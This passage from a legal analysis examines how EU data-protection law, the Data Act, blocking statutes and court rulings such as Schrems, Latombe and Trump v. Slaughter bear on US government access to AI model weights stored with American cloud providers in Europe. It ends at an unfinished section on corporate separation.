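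The test could still change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They prefer a new article on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note, explains that such measures can make data anonymous to an outsider even if the original company can still identify people. A host might argue similarly that weights it cannot read are not personal data in its hands. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament is not expected to adopt a position before early 2027, according to an industry letter cited by the law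 firm Simmons & Simmons in *Regulating Data* (2026).

Unpublished weights are usually trade secrets as well, and a file can be both a trade secret and personal data. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret and valuable because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive does not specifically forbid complying with foreign orders, but it does forbid disclosing a trade secret in breach of a duty of confidence. It allows disclosures that EU or member-state law requires or permits, but an American warrant is not part of either body of law. A host's contract may weaken this protection if it lets the host make any disclosure that its home country's law requires.

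### GDPR Article 48

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment or administrative decision that requires disclosure of personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The article covers orders to controllers, which decide how and why to use the data, and to processors, such as cloud hosts, which handle it for them. But it leaves other lawful grounds for transfer intact, so it is not an absolute ban.

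The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) sets out how companies should respond to foreign authorities' requests for personal data. The law firm Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR* describes a two-step test, in which the company needs a legal basis for processing the data and a separate ground for sending it abroad. An American warrant does not itself provide the legal basis, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member-state law. In 2019, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor found little room for disclosures under the CLOUD Act without an international agreement, except in emergencies that threaten someone's vital interests.

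Article 48 fits poorly with the most likely order in Case A, where a French developer's weights sit in an American provider's Frankfurt region. The American court would address the order to the parent company, which might then ask its European subsidiary for the file. According to the consultancy 2B Advice's *Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the final guidelines place such internal requests outside Article 48 and under the GDPR's general rules on transfers. Breaching either carries the same maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A processor must tell the controller about a foreign request immediately, unless the law prohibits doing so.

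### Data Act Articles 32 and 28

Article 32 of the Data Act protects weights that pass the EDPB's anonymity test. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the article applies to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Non-EU providers must obey it if they serve customers in the EU. The Act's definition of a data processing service refers to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can obtain on demand. An operator that rents out floor space, or builds a cluster for a single developer, could argue that it provides no such service.

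Providers must take all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or member-state law. The preamble names trade secrets among the interests at stake and encryption among the possible measures. As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. In the absence of an agreement, a provider facing a conflict of laws may still hand over the data if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

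- It requires the order to be specific and to set out its reasons and proportionality.
- A court can review the provider's reasoned objection.
- That court has the power to take due account of the interests that European law protects.

An American warrant for one named file might well pass, because it is specific, a judge has approved it, and American courts can weigh foreign interests. A section 702 directive looks much weaker. The surveillance court approves yearly procedures instead of individual targets, and the power applies regardless of any other law, which leaves a judge little room to consider European interests.

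It is unclear whether these conditions are available for American orders, because the EU and the United States have had a mutual legal assistance agreement in force since 2010. On a strict reading, prosecutors must use that agreement. On a looser reading, an order that does not rely on the agreement counts as one made in its absence, so the conditions are available. The strict reading gives the developer far more protection.

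A provider may ask a national authority whether the order meets the conditions, and must do so if it thinks national security or defence interests are involved. It can refuse the order if the authority finds that the conditions are not met or does not reply within a month. An American judge may want the data before that month is over. The provider must also warn the customer before complying, unless secrecy is needed to protect a law-enforcement operation.

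The penalties for breaching Article 32 are uncertain because each member state sets its own. Data protection authorities can impose GDPR-scale fines for breaches of some parts of the Data Act, but not of Article 32. According to *Data Act across the EU* (2026), many countries were still late with their enforcement laws in February 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law in March (datenschutz notizen's *Data Act implementation in Germany*), and the federal network agency can impose the fines there (the law firm HÄRTING's *Data Act Implementation Act (DADG)*). But a company with offices in several member states is regulated by the one where it has its main establishment. For a large American provider, that is often Ireland or Luxembourg, even when the weights are stored in Frankfurt.

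Article 28 requires providers to publish the jurisdiction that governs the infrastructure of each service, along with a general description of their measures against unlawful foreign access. Their contracts must list the web pages with this information. This helps a developer compare services, but the article does not mention the provider's owner. An American company could publish "Germany" for its Frankfurt servers without disclosing that American courts can order its parent to produce the data.

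The EU has not amended either article so far. A comparison by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) shows that the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would leave Article 28 unchanged and extend Article 32 to other bodies, such as data intermediaries, on the same conditions. Another clause would weaken Article 28 indirectly by exempting many customised services from most of the Data Act's chapter on switching providers, which contains Article 28, if the customer signed the contract by 12 September 2025. A tailored AI platform might qualify for this exemption, but basic rented infrastructure would not.

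During the negotiations, the Council's presidency also declined to mention criminal law explicitly in Article 32, because the term "national law" already includes it. A conflict with a national criminal prohibition, such as the one in France, can therefore trigger the article.

### The French and Chinese blocking laws

France's 1968 blocking statute, strengthened in 1980, forbids French nationals and residents, and the staff of companies with an establishment in France, to give foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm the country's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also forbids anyone to seek or supply such information as evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels. Model weights are plainly technical information. An individual who breaks the law risks six months in prison and an €18,000 fine, and a company risks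 a fine of up to €90,000.

The statute clearly binds the operator and its employees in Case B, where a French-controlled service runs licensed American software. It is a weaker constraint in Case A, because an engineer in Seattle could copy the file from Frankfurt without involving anyone in France.

French prosecutors have rarely used the statute. The best-known conviction is of a French lawyer who sought information for a Californian lawsuit. France's highest court upheld the lawyer's €10,000 fine in 2007. Since 2022, companies that receive a foreign demand have had to report it to the government's economic security office, SISSE, which gives an opinion within a month on whether the statute applies. A company can show that opinion to an American judge as evidence that France takes the matter seriously. A 2019 report by the French MP Raphaël Gauvain recommended much higher penalties and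 GDPR-style sanctions on cloud hosts that pass companies' data to foreign authorities outside treaty channels.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is broader. Organisations and individuals in China may not give foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies any data stored in the country without official approval. The ban applies whether or not the data is personal, secret or important to national security, so it always covers weights stored there. A company can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million (roughly $700,000) if the consequences are serious, and may lose its business licence, which would worry a large company far more than the fine. The staff responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

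### How American courts weigh foreign prohibitions

A foreign law that forbids disclosure does not automatically excuse a party from an American court's order to produce evidence. The leading case, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), arose from the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa. The manufacturers argued that the injured parties had to request evidence through an international convention, and that the French blocking statute forbade any other route. The Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that a blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence.

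The Court did require judges to consider comity, meaning respect for another country's laws and interests. It listed five factors:

- how important the evidence is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or compliance would harm those of the other country

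Many courts also consider the hardship that compliance would cause and whether the company has acted in good faith. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's lawsuit for failure to produce documents, because the company had tried to produce them and Swiss criminal law prevented it. A real threat of prosecution can therefore reduce the punishment for refusal even if it does not cancel the order. Objections based on European privacy law have had mixed success. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a federal court in California ordered a company to produce a British employee's emails despite the company's GDPR objections.

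A 2019 appeals ruling, *In re Sealed Case*, shows that American courts may order companies to produce records over a foreign government's objection when national security is involved. American investigators wanted records from three Chinese banks about a Hong Kong company suspected of laundering money for North Korea. The banks said Chinese law allowed them to produce the records only through the two countries' legal assistance agreement, and China's justice ministry supported them. The judge ordered production anyway, held the banks in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines during the appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the contempt orders. It gave great weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's nuclear programme and to China's poor record of answering requests under the agreement.

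The ruling is a strong precedent, but a weights case would differ in some ways. The court upheld a subpoena to one bank that had no American branch, but it did so under a special law on foreign banks with accounts in the United States, and no such law exists for foreign cloud providers. Prosecutors would also find it harder to show urgency in a case about a commercial model than in one about North Korean weapons finance. Germany and France can also argue that their treaty channels work better than China's.

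### The CLOUD Act's comity motion

The CLOUD Act gives cloud providers a more specific way to object. A provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court then weighs factors including the penalties the provider might face, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators can get the data another way.

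A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. The United Kingdom and Australia have agreements in force. The EU began talks in 2019 but has no agreement, so neither French nor German law can support the motion. The Act also requires partner governments to remove legal barriers to each other's requests, so the motion is available mainly for countries that have already agreed to reduce the conflicts it addresses.

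In other cases, the CLOUD Act preserves whatever comity analysis the courts already allowed. A provider in Case A can still cite *Aérospatiale*, but it has no statutory right to have the judge apply the Act's factors. The law is also less settled on how comity applies to a warrant than to a subpoena or a request in a civil lawsuit.

The United States has its own blocking rule in the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars covered providers from giving the contents of customers' files to foreign governments, except in response to orders under an executive agreement. This could help the American developer in Case C if an American provider runs the Gulf data centre and receives a demand from local police, though the police could still seize the machines.

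### A worked example

Suppose a federal prosecutor is investigating whether the French developer in Case A copied an American rival's model. A judge issues a gag order and a warrant that requires the American provider to produce the weights file from Frankfurt. The provider can read the file and has a worldwide annual turnover of €100 billion.

The provider must first work out which European law applies. That depends on what went into the training data and how well the model resists extraction. Only the developer knows this, and the gag order prevents the provider from asking, so the provider would have to prepare for both a GDPR breach and a Data Act breach.

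In the American court, the provider would argue that the file was created abroad and that prosecutors could ask Germany for help under the treaty. It could also propose that a neutral expert compare the two models in Frankfurt, so that the weights stay there. The prosecutor would reply that the request covers a single file, that the comparison is central to the case, and that a treaty request could take months. The court would probably order the provider to hand over the file, perhaps with strict limits on who may see it, although the offer of a local comparison gives the provider a respectable argument.

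If the provider still refused, the judge could impose the same $50,000 a day as in the Chinese banks case, or a penalty that grows. In 2023, a federal judge fined Twitter $350,000 for producing data from Donald Trump's account three days late. The fine had started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. The total after *n* days, in dollars, is:

$$F(n) = 50{,}000 \times (2^{n} - 1)$$

| Choice | Legal basis | Penalty for this provider |
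|---|---|---|
| Refuse | US contempt, flat daily fine | $1.5 million after 30 days |
| Refuse | US contempt, daily doubling | $51 million after 10 days; $6.6 billion after 17 |
| Comply | GDPR, if the weights contain personal data | Up to €4 billion |
| Comply | Data Act, if they do not | Set by the responsible member state |
| Comply | French blocking statute, if it applies | Up to €90,000, plus possible prison for individuals |

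The maximum GDPR fine of €4 billion is far larger than the flat American fine, which would take more than two centuries to reach that amount. But the provider must also weigh how likely each fine is. The American judge knows about the refusal and can fine the company immediately, whereas a European regulator would first have to learn of a secret disclosure and then prove a breach. If the provider put the chance of the maximum GDPR fine at 1%, its expected cost would be €40 million. The doubling fine would exceed that on the tenth day, but the flat fine would take more than two years, so a provider that expected only a flat fine might find it worthwhile to keep fighting.

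### The case for and against blocking laws

The best argument for these laws is that they give a court a conflict of laws to weigh when it considers comity. Without a foreign prohibition, a provider can complain only of inconvenience or damage to its reputation. A prohibition with realistic penalties lets it argue hardship, and lets its customers' government explain to the court why the treaty route matters. Enforcement strengthens this argument. American judges have often discounted the French statute because prosecutions are rare, and a few well-publicised fines under the GDPR or the Data Act would make European objections harder to dismiss.

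Blocking laws can also push governments towards treaties. British investigators long complained that the American rule kept them from getting messages directly from American companies, even in purely British cases. That frustration was a major reason for the executive agreement between the two countries. But American companies had good reason to obey the American rule, because their headquarters and most of their staff were under American jurisdiction. In Case A, by contrast, Europe is trying to restrain a company whose home government is making the demand.

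The main argument against relying on such laws is that they penalize the provider only after the data has been disclosed. A fine can't retrieve a copied weights file, and the money goes to the state instead of the developer. The developer could sue the provider for damages, but a gag order might keep the disclosure secret for years. Article 32's duty to take preventive measures is more useful because a regulator could in principle act against a provider with weak safeguards before any foreign order arrives.

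Critics also object that blocking laws punish companies for a dispute between governments. A provider that has lost every appeal against an order must still break one country's law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* proposal acknowledges that the large companies that dominate the European cloud market are still subject to foreign data-access laws that may conflict with EU rules.

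## What the data-transfer court cases decided

The GDPR also restricts exports of personal data, even when no foreign authority has asked for the data. A company may send personal data out of the EU only on certain legal grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Without one, most companies use standard contractual clauses, which are EU-approved terms that bind the foreign recipient. Courts and regulators have decided how far companies can rely on either when the recipient's own government can order it to disclose the data. They have also ruled on data that stays in Europe on an American-owned company's servers, which is how the French developer in Case A stores its weights.

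| Decision | Shield tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Schrems I*, EU Court of Justice, 2015 | Safe Harbour adequacy decision | Struck down |
| *Schrems II*, EU Court of Justice, 2020 | Privacy Shield adequacy decision; standard contractual clauses | Privacy Shield struck down; clauses upheld with conditions |
| Health Data Hub, French Council of State, 2020 | European hosting by Microsoft under contract | Hosting continued, with more safeguards |
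| Doctolib, French Council of State, 2021 | European hosting by Amazon, with encryption | Hosting continued |
| Karlsruhe Higher Regional Court, 2022 | A bidder's promise to keep data in Germany | Public buyers may rely on it |
| TikTok, Irish Data Protection Commission, 2025 | Standard contractual clauses for access from China | €530 million fine and an order to stop, which a court put on hold |
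| *Latombe*, EU General Court, 2025 | Data Privacy Framework adequacy decision | Upheld; appeal pending |

### Schrems I and Schrems II

In 2013, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Facebook, whose Irish subsidiary sent users' data to the United States. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just leaked documents about American surveillance of such data. The regulator declined to investigate because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that American companies offered adequate protection if they signed up to privacy principles called Safe Harbour.

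The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down the Safe Harbour decision in October 2015. It interpreted the "adequate" protection required for data transfers as protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. Safe Harbour bound only the companies that joined, and even they had to set its privacy principles aside when American national security or law enforcement required it. The Court also objected that American law allowed general access to the content of communications and gave Europeans no legal remedy.

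In 2016, the Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Facebook, meanwhile, said it relied mainly on standard contractual clauses, so Schrems challenged those too.

In July 2020, the Court struck down Privacy Shield. It found that section 702 and Executive Order 12333 allowed more collection than strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. The ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State and could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

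The Court upheld the standard clauses, even though it accepted that a contract cannot bind a government that has not signed it. The exporter must therefore check, before sending data, whether the recipient's national law allows the recipient to comply with the clauses. If it does not, the exporter must either stop the transfer or add safeguards that solve the problem. If the exporter does neither, a regulator must intervene.

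In recommendations from 2021, the EDPB accepted strong encryption as a sufficient safeguard for stored data if the exporter keeps the keys. But it could not think of an effective technical measure for a cloud provider that needs readable data and whose government has excessive powers of access. A provider that serves a model usually needs readable weights, so on this view the clauses would not justify sending such a provider weights that contain personal data.

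Enforcement took much longer. In May 2023, nearly ten years after Schrems's first complaint, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend transfers to the United States. Seven weeks later, before the suspension deadline, the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision that gave Meta a lawful way to continue the transfers.

### Executive Order 14086 and the review court

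That decision created the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers American organisations that certify they follow its principles. More than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The framework depends on Executive Order 14086, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2022 to answer the Court's objections in *Schrems II*.

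The order requires signals intelligence, the interception or collection of electronic communications and data, to be necessary and proportionate to an approved intelligence priority. Agencies may collect data in bulk only when targeted collection cannot meet that priority, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* explains. The order also gives Europeans a way to complain:

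1. A person complains to the data protection authority in their own country, without having to prove that an agency collected their data. The authority passes the complaint to the United States.
2. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates and can order a remedy.
3. The person can appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department. Three judges examine the classified file, and a special advocate represents the person's interests.
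4. The agencies must obey the court's decision. The person learns only that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy, and not which of the two happened.

Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that ordinary US federal courts can hear only people who show a concrete injury, which most targets of secret surveillance cannot do. A Justice Department regulation therefore set up this body as a separate court outside the ordinary judiciary. Its judges come from outside the government, serve fixed terms and can lose their posts only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

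The order's rule on trade secrets is more directly relevant to weights. It bars agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets or private commercial information to give American companies or industries a competitive advantage, but allows them to collect the same information to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners. A 2014 presidential directive with a nearly identical rule added that detecting trade or sanctions violations did not count as seeking a competitive advantage.

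An American agency is not allowed to take a French developer's unpublished model weights to help an American rival win customers, but it may take them to find out whether the model can plan cyberattacks. Security reasons are easier to give for more capable models, so the rule gives the least protection to the most valuable weights. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which purpose an agency had, since the collection is secret.

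The developer could not take the matter to the review court, because a complaint must come from an individual and concern that person's own information, sent from the EU to the United States. The order creates no other right that anyone can enforce in court. It covers only signals intelligence, so it does not restrict a prosecutor who has a warrant for the weights.

### Latombe and the pending appeal

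Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework in the General Court, the EU's lower court. He argued that the review court depended on the American executive, and that US agencies could still collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or other independent authority. JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* adds that he criticised American rules on data security and automated decisions.

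The General Court rejected every claim on 3 September 2025. It accepted the review court as independent because of the rules for appointing and removing its judges. According to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, the court also noted that the attorney general and intelligence agencies may not hinder or improperly influence the judges' work. According to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025), a passage in *Schrems II* helped the Commission because it allows a body outside the judiciary to provide redress if it offers equivalent guarantees. The General Court interpreted *Schrems II* as requiring judicial review of bulk collection after the event, but not approval beforehand.

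Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, considers this softer than the Court of Justice's approach, partly because the judgment requires "substantial" instead of "essential" equivalence. That difference seems to come from translation, because the English version uses the usual phrase and the French version of *Schrems I* also says "substantially". Her point about timing is more serious. The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's later removal of members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left the board unable to function. The attorney general consults the board when choosing judges for the review court, and the board also checks how the complaints system works.

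Latombe appealed on four grounds (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Two concern the review court, including whether an executive regulation can establish a tribunal "by law", and one concerns prior approval of bulk collection. The fourth concerns the president's power under the order to secretly update the permitted objectives of bulk collection. If an unpublished update can expand what agencies may do, foreigners cannot be sure what the order currently forbids.

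Duball reports that the appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026. The appeal may not settle whether the framework is lawful today, because the Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law and this one concerns a judgment about the situation in 2023. The Court could also dismiss the case if it finds that the adequacy decision does not affect Latombe personally enough for him to sue. A case that starts in a national court, as both *Schrems* cases did, avoids these problems. In *Schrems I*, the Court said it must take account of events after the Commission's decision.

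### Whether the framework survives Trump v. Slaughter

The most important later event is a US Supreme Court ruling about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. President Trump had dismissed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving any of the reasons the law required. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict the president's power in this way. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases or sues companies, so the president must be able to control it.

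EU treaty law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether another country has one when assessing that country. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), pointed out in a letter to the Commission, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, that the adequacy decision expressly relies on the limits the Supreme Court had just struck down, and she asked the Commission to assess the consequences. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) goes further and argues that the FTC no longer meets the European standard. It suggests that the president could restore the agency's independence by executive order, at least for European data, but describes this as unlikely.

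US and EU officials dispute that the ruling endangers the framework. At a conference in November, the US Commerce Department's director for the framework said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments, according to Duball. A European Commission official called the matter an "ongoing assessment" and said it mainly concerned the framework's commercial side.

For a developer worried about compelled access, the review court matters more than the commercial side, because the FTC has no authority over intelligence agencies. In *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems's organisation noyb argues that the ruling undermines the review court too, because if Congress cannot create an independent executive body, a president cannot create one by executive order. noyb applies the same reasoning to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Any president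 can also revoke the order that created the review court.

Christakis, Propp and Swire, three academics who work on transatlantic data law, give three replies:

- The ruling stops Congress from restricting the president, but does not stop the executive from restricting itself. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the executive must obey its own regulation while it remains in force.
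- The Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress can protect judges outside the ordinary judiciary, such as those of the Tax Court.
- The review court's judges are "inferior officers", appointed by a department head to do a limited job. Earlier precedents allow such officers to have protection from dismissal, and the Supreme Court did not overrule them.

The first reply refutes noyb's claim that the ruling applies equally to the review court, since a president who accepts a limit loses nothing that the Constitution guarantees. But that limit protects the judges only while the regulation is in force. Christakis and colleagues say the Justice Department could repeal the regulation only through a public, reasoned procedure. That may be optimistic, because American law exempts rules involving foreign affairs from the usual public consultation, and the president can revoke the underlying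 order with a signature.

The other two replies are less certain. Christakis and colleagues write that eight justices "rejected" extending the ruling to adjudicators or inferior officers, but the majority only postponed the question of adjudicators. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) argues that the opinion's broad definition of executive power makes the outlook for independent judges outside the ordinary courts "dim". The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) also describes new doubts about inferior officers, and the Congressional Research Service lists both questions as open. One difference that favours the review court is that it hears complaints against the government itself, while the Supreme Court was concerned with agencies that enforce laws against private parties.

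The review court probably survives *Slaughter* under American law, but its independence in practice is more doubtful. Verfassungsblog notes that the removed Democratic members of the intelligence oversight bodies say their dismissal violated the executive order that was supposed to bind the president. As of August, an appeals court had paused the resulting lawsuit to wait for *Slaughter*. Regardless of the ruling in *Nixon*, the promise of self-restraint is worth less if the president can ignore the order in this way without consequences.

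If the Court of Justice struck down the framework, the effect on the standard clauses would depend on its reasons. If the only problem were the FTC, companies could keep sending data under the clauses, which never depended on that agency. If the Court found American surveillance law or the review court inadequate, the clauses would be at risk too, because exporters rely on the same safeguards when they assess American law. Schrems has announced a new challenge but had not filed it by 19 November. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, think the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision, but advise companies to assume that the Court might annul it.

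### American-owned servers in Europe

None of these rulings directly settles Case A, where the weights stay in Frankfurt and the provider has promised not to send them abroad. Courts have had to decide whether such hosting is unlawful simply because the provider has an American parent company.

France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, first considered this in October 2020. The Health Data Hub, a state platform for medical research, stored pseudonymised health records with Microsoft in the Netherlands, and opponents asked an urgent-applications judge to suspend this storage. The judge accepted that American authorities might order Microsoft to hand over data, but found no violation serious and obvious enough to justify suspending it immediately. *Schrems II* had concerned transfers to the United States, not storage in Europe, and the platform was useful for research during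 the pandemic. The judge did order the Hub to obtain stronger contractual guarantees from Microsoft.

In March 2021, the same court considered Doctolib, a French company that took bookings for COVID-19 vaccinations and stored the data with Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary. The servers were in France and Germany. The judge again allowed the hosting, for these reasons:

- The data covered people's identities and appointments, but not the medical reasons for their vaccination.
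- Doctolib deleted the data within three months of the appointment, and users could delete it sooner.
- Amazon had agreed to challenge any foreign demand that was too general or broke European rules.
- Doctolib encrypted the data, and a trusted third party in France held the keys.

Model weights would do badly on most of this list. The file is extremely sensitive for its owner, and the developer needs to keep it as long as the model is in service. A demand for one named file is not too general. The ruling on encryption is the most useful precedent, but the judge was considering a booking database, not a model in service. The procedure also made both cases easier for the hosts, because urgent applications succeed only if the illegality is obvious.

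In September 2022, the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe, Germany, held that a public buyer may rely on a bidder's clear promise to process data only in Germany unless there are concrete reasons to doubt it. Two public hospital companies wanted to buy software for managing patients' discharge, and one bidder planned to use the Luxembourg subsidiary of an American cloud company. A public procurement tribunal had excluded the bid because the American parent might gain access to the data. The court reversed that decision and held that a buyer need not assume the subsidiary would follow unlawful instructions from its parent.

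The Karlsruhe ruling is about whether a buyer acted reasonably. The court did not investigate whether the subsidiary could resist an American order, or whether the parent's staff could copy the data without the subsidiary's help. A developer can cite the ruling to show that it chose its host lawfully, but this would not help if the host then handed over the weights.

The EU's General Court has taken a similar view. In *Bindl v Commission* (January 2025), it awarded a German man €400 because a Commission website had sent his internet address to Meta in the United States. It rejected his claim over data sent to an Amazon server in Munich, because the mere risk that American authorities might obtain data through Amazon did not amount to a transfer. For Case A, this means the transfer rules probably do not apply until the weights leave Europe.

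### The TikTok decision and access from China

On 2 May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced a decision against TikTok that applied the *Schrems II* test to Chinese law. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, stored European users' data outside China but let staff in China view some of it remotely. The regulator treated this access as a transfer to China, and TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses to justify the transfer.

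TikTok's own assessment had found that several Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and national intelligence, differed materially from EU standards. The regulator ruled against TikTok because the company had not verified and demonstrated that the data would receive protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. It did not find that the Chinese government had obtained any data through TikTok. It fined the company €530 million, including €45 million for not telling users enough about the transfers, and ordered it to stop sending data to China unless it complied within six months.

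The case also shows how hard it is for a regulator to check where data is stored. TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025, it disclosed that it had found some there two months earlier, and the regulator opened another inquiry. TikTok appealed the main decision, and the Irish High Court suspended the order to stop transfers while it considers the appeal, so access from China could continue.

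In Case B, a French operator runs American software. If the American licensor's engineers can log in and read weights that contain personal data, a regulator could treat that access as a transfer to the United States, even though the file never leaves France. The operator would then have to show that the data remained protected. If it cut off the engineers' access to avoid this duty, it would also remove the easiest way for the US government to reach the weights.

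### Applying the rulings to weights

These rulings protect weights only if the weights fail the EDPB's anonymity test and so count as personal data. A developer whose model was trained only on protein structures or synthetic text could not rely on the rulings, however valuable its weights were.

Even when the weights contain personal data, the rights belong to the people the data describes. The developer is usually the exporter, the party that regulators investigate and fine. A French developer that moved such weights to an American data centre might have to prove that American law protected the people in its training data, and a regulator could order it to bring them back. That order would not keep the weights secret from the US government if an agency already had a copy.

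Stopping transfers is also a poor remedy for model weights. When a regulator stops a flow of personal data, it protects everyone whose data would have been sent later. But weights can be copied out in a single transfer that takes minutes, and Schrems waited almost a decade for the order against Meta. None of the rulings requires a foreign government to withdraw a demand or delete what it has received.

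Still, the rulings indirectly influenced the United States, which adopted Executive Order 14086 because the Court of Justice had twice disrupted a flow of data that American companies needed. Europe had leverage because it could keep stopping transfers until American rules changed. It has less leverage when weights are already stored in Europe on an American company's servers, because the US government can seek them without a European decision to allow a transfer.

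### Whether a government can bind itself

Chavez thinks that no contract or company structure can put an American-owned cloud beyond the US government's reach, so he concludes that foreign customers should seek limits from the government itself, since only it can agree to use its power less.

Chavez points to earlier cases in which the United States accepted such limits. In 2006, the *New York Times* revealed that the US Treasury was obtaining European payment data from SWIFT, the financial messaging network. European governments then won oversight of each request, limits on how the Treasury could use the data, and redress for the people affected. For criminal investigations, Chavez proposes that prosecutors normally request data from a trusted partner's organisations, or through their government, rather than from the cloud provider. The organisation would receive notice and a chance to object.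 Justice Department guidance from 2017 already contains a version of this approach.

A private AI developer might gain little from the proposal, because Chavez would reserve this treatment for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure or essential services. A French laboratory that sells a chatbot would probably not qualify, but one whose model runs hospitals or power networks might. The proposal also allows exceptions, which would likely include a trade-secrets investigation into the developer itself, since prosecutors would worry that a suspect might alter the evidence.

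Chavez illustrates how easily such limits disappear with Biden's 2023 order requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Executive Order 14086 has lasted longer, but a president can revoke it the same way. Chavez describes the imbalance as "permanent power, temporary restraint" because the CLOUD Act remains in force until Congress repeals it, while a president can at any time withdraw a promise to use it sparingly.

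He proposes writing the limits into statute and also protecting the officials who judge complaints. *Slaughter* makes it harder to protect those officials, because the president can argue that Congress interferes with executive power if it shields them from dismissal. Protecting them by executive order would avoid that objection, but a later president could revoke the order. Congress might avoid the problem by keeping the judges' role narrow enough for them to count as inferior officers, or by using ordinary federal courts. Ordinary courts might suit a company better than an individual, because the loss of a trade secret is a concrete injury, though the company would first have to discover the loss.

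A temporary limit can still be useful. Executive Order 14086 has stayed in force for four years and through a change of president, and the weights of a leading model may lose much of their commercial value within a year or two as better models appear. Revoking a public commitment also damages the government's credibility. Chavez gives the example of the US promise to keep supplying the United Arab Emirates with AI chips, which officials have called "ironclad". Secret exceptions don't cause this damage, however, because the foreign customer never learns that the government has changed its mind.

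The most durable commitment among his examples concerns GPS. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Once those satellites are in orbit, a new president cannot restore that ability by signing an order. The closest equivalent for weights would be a hosting service built so that the provider cannot read its customers' files, which a provider can offer without waiting for the US government to act.

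## Separating the operating company from its foreign parent

An American cloud provider can serve its European customers through a separate company, which might be a subsidiary, an independent trustee or a locally owned firm that licenses the provider's software. A US court can still serve an order on the American company under any of these arrangements, but the arrangement can change what that company is able to produce.

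### How American courts decide who controls a file

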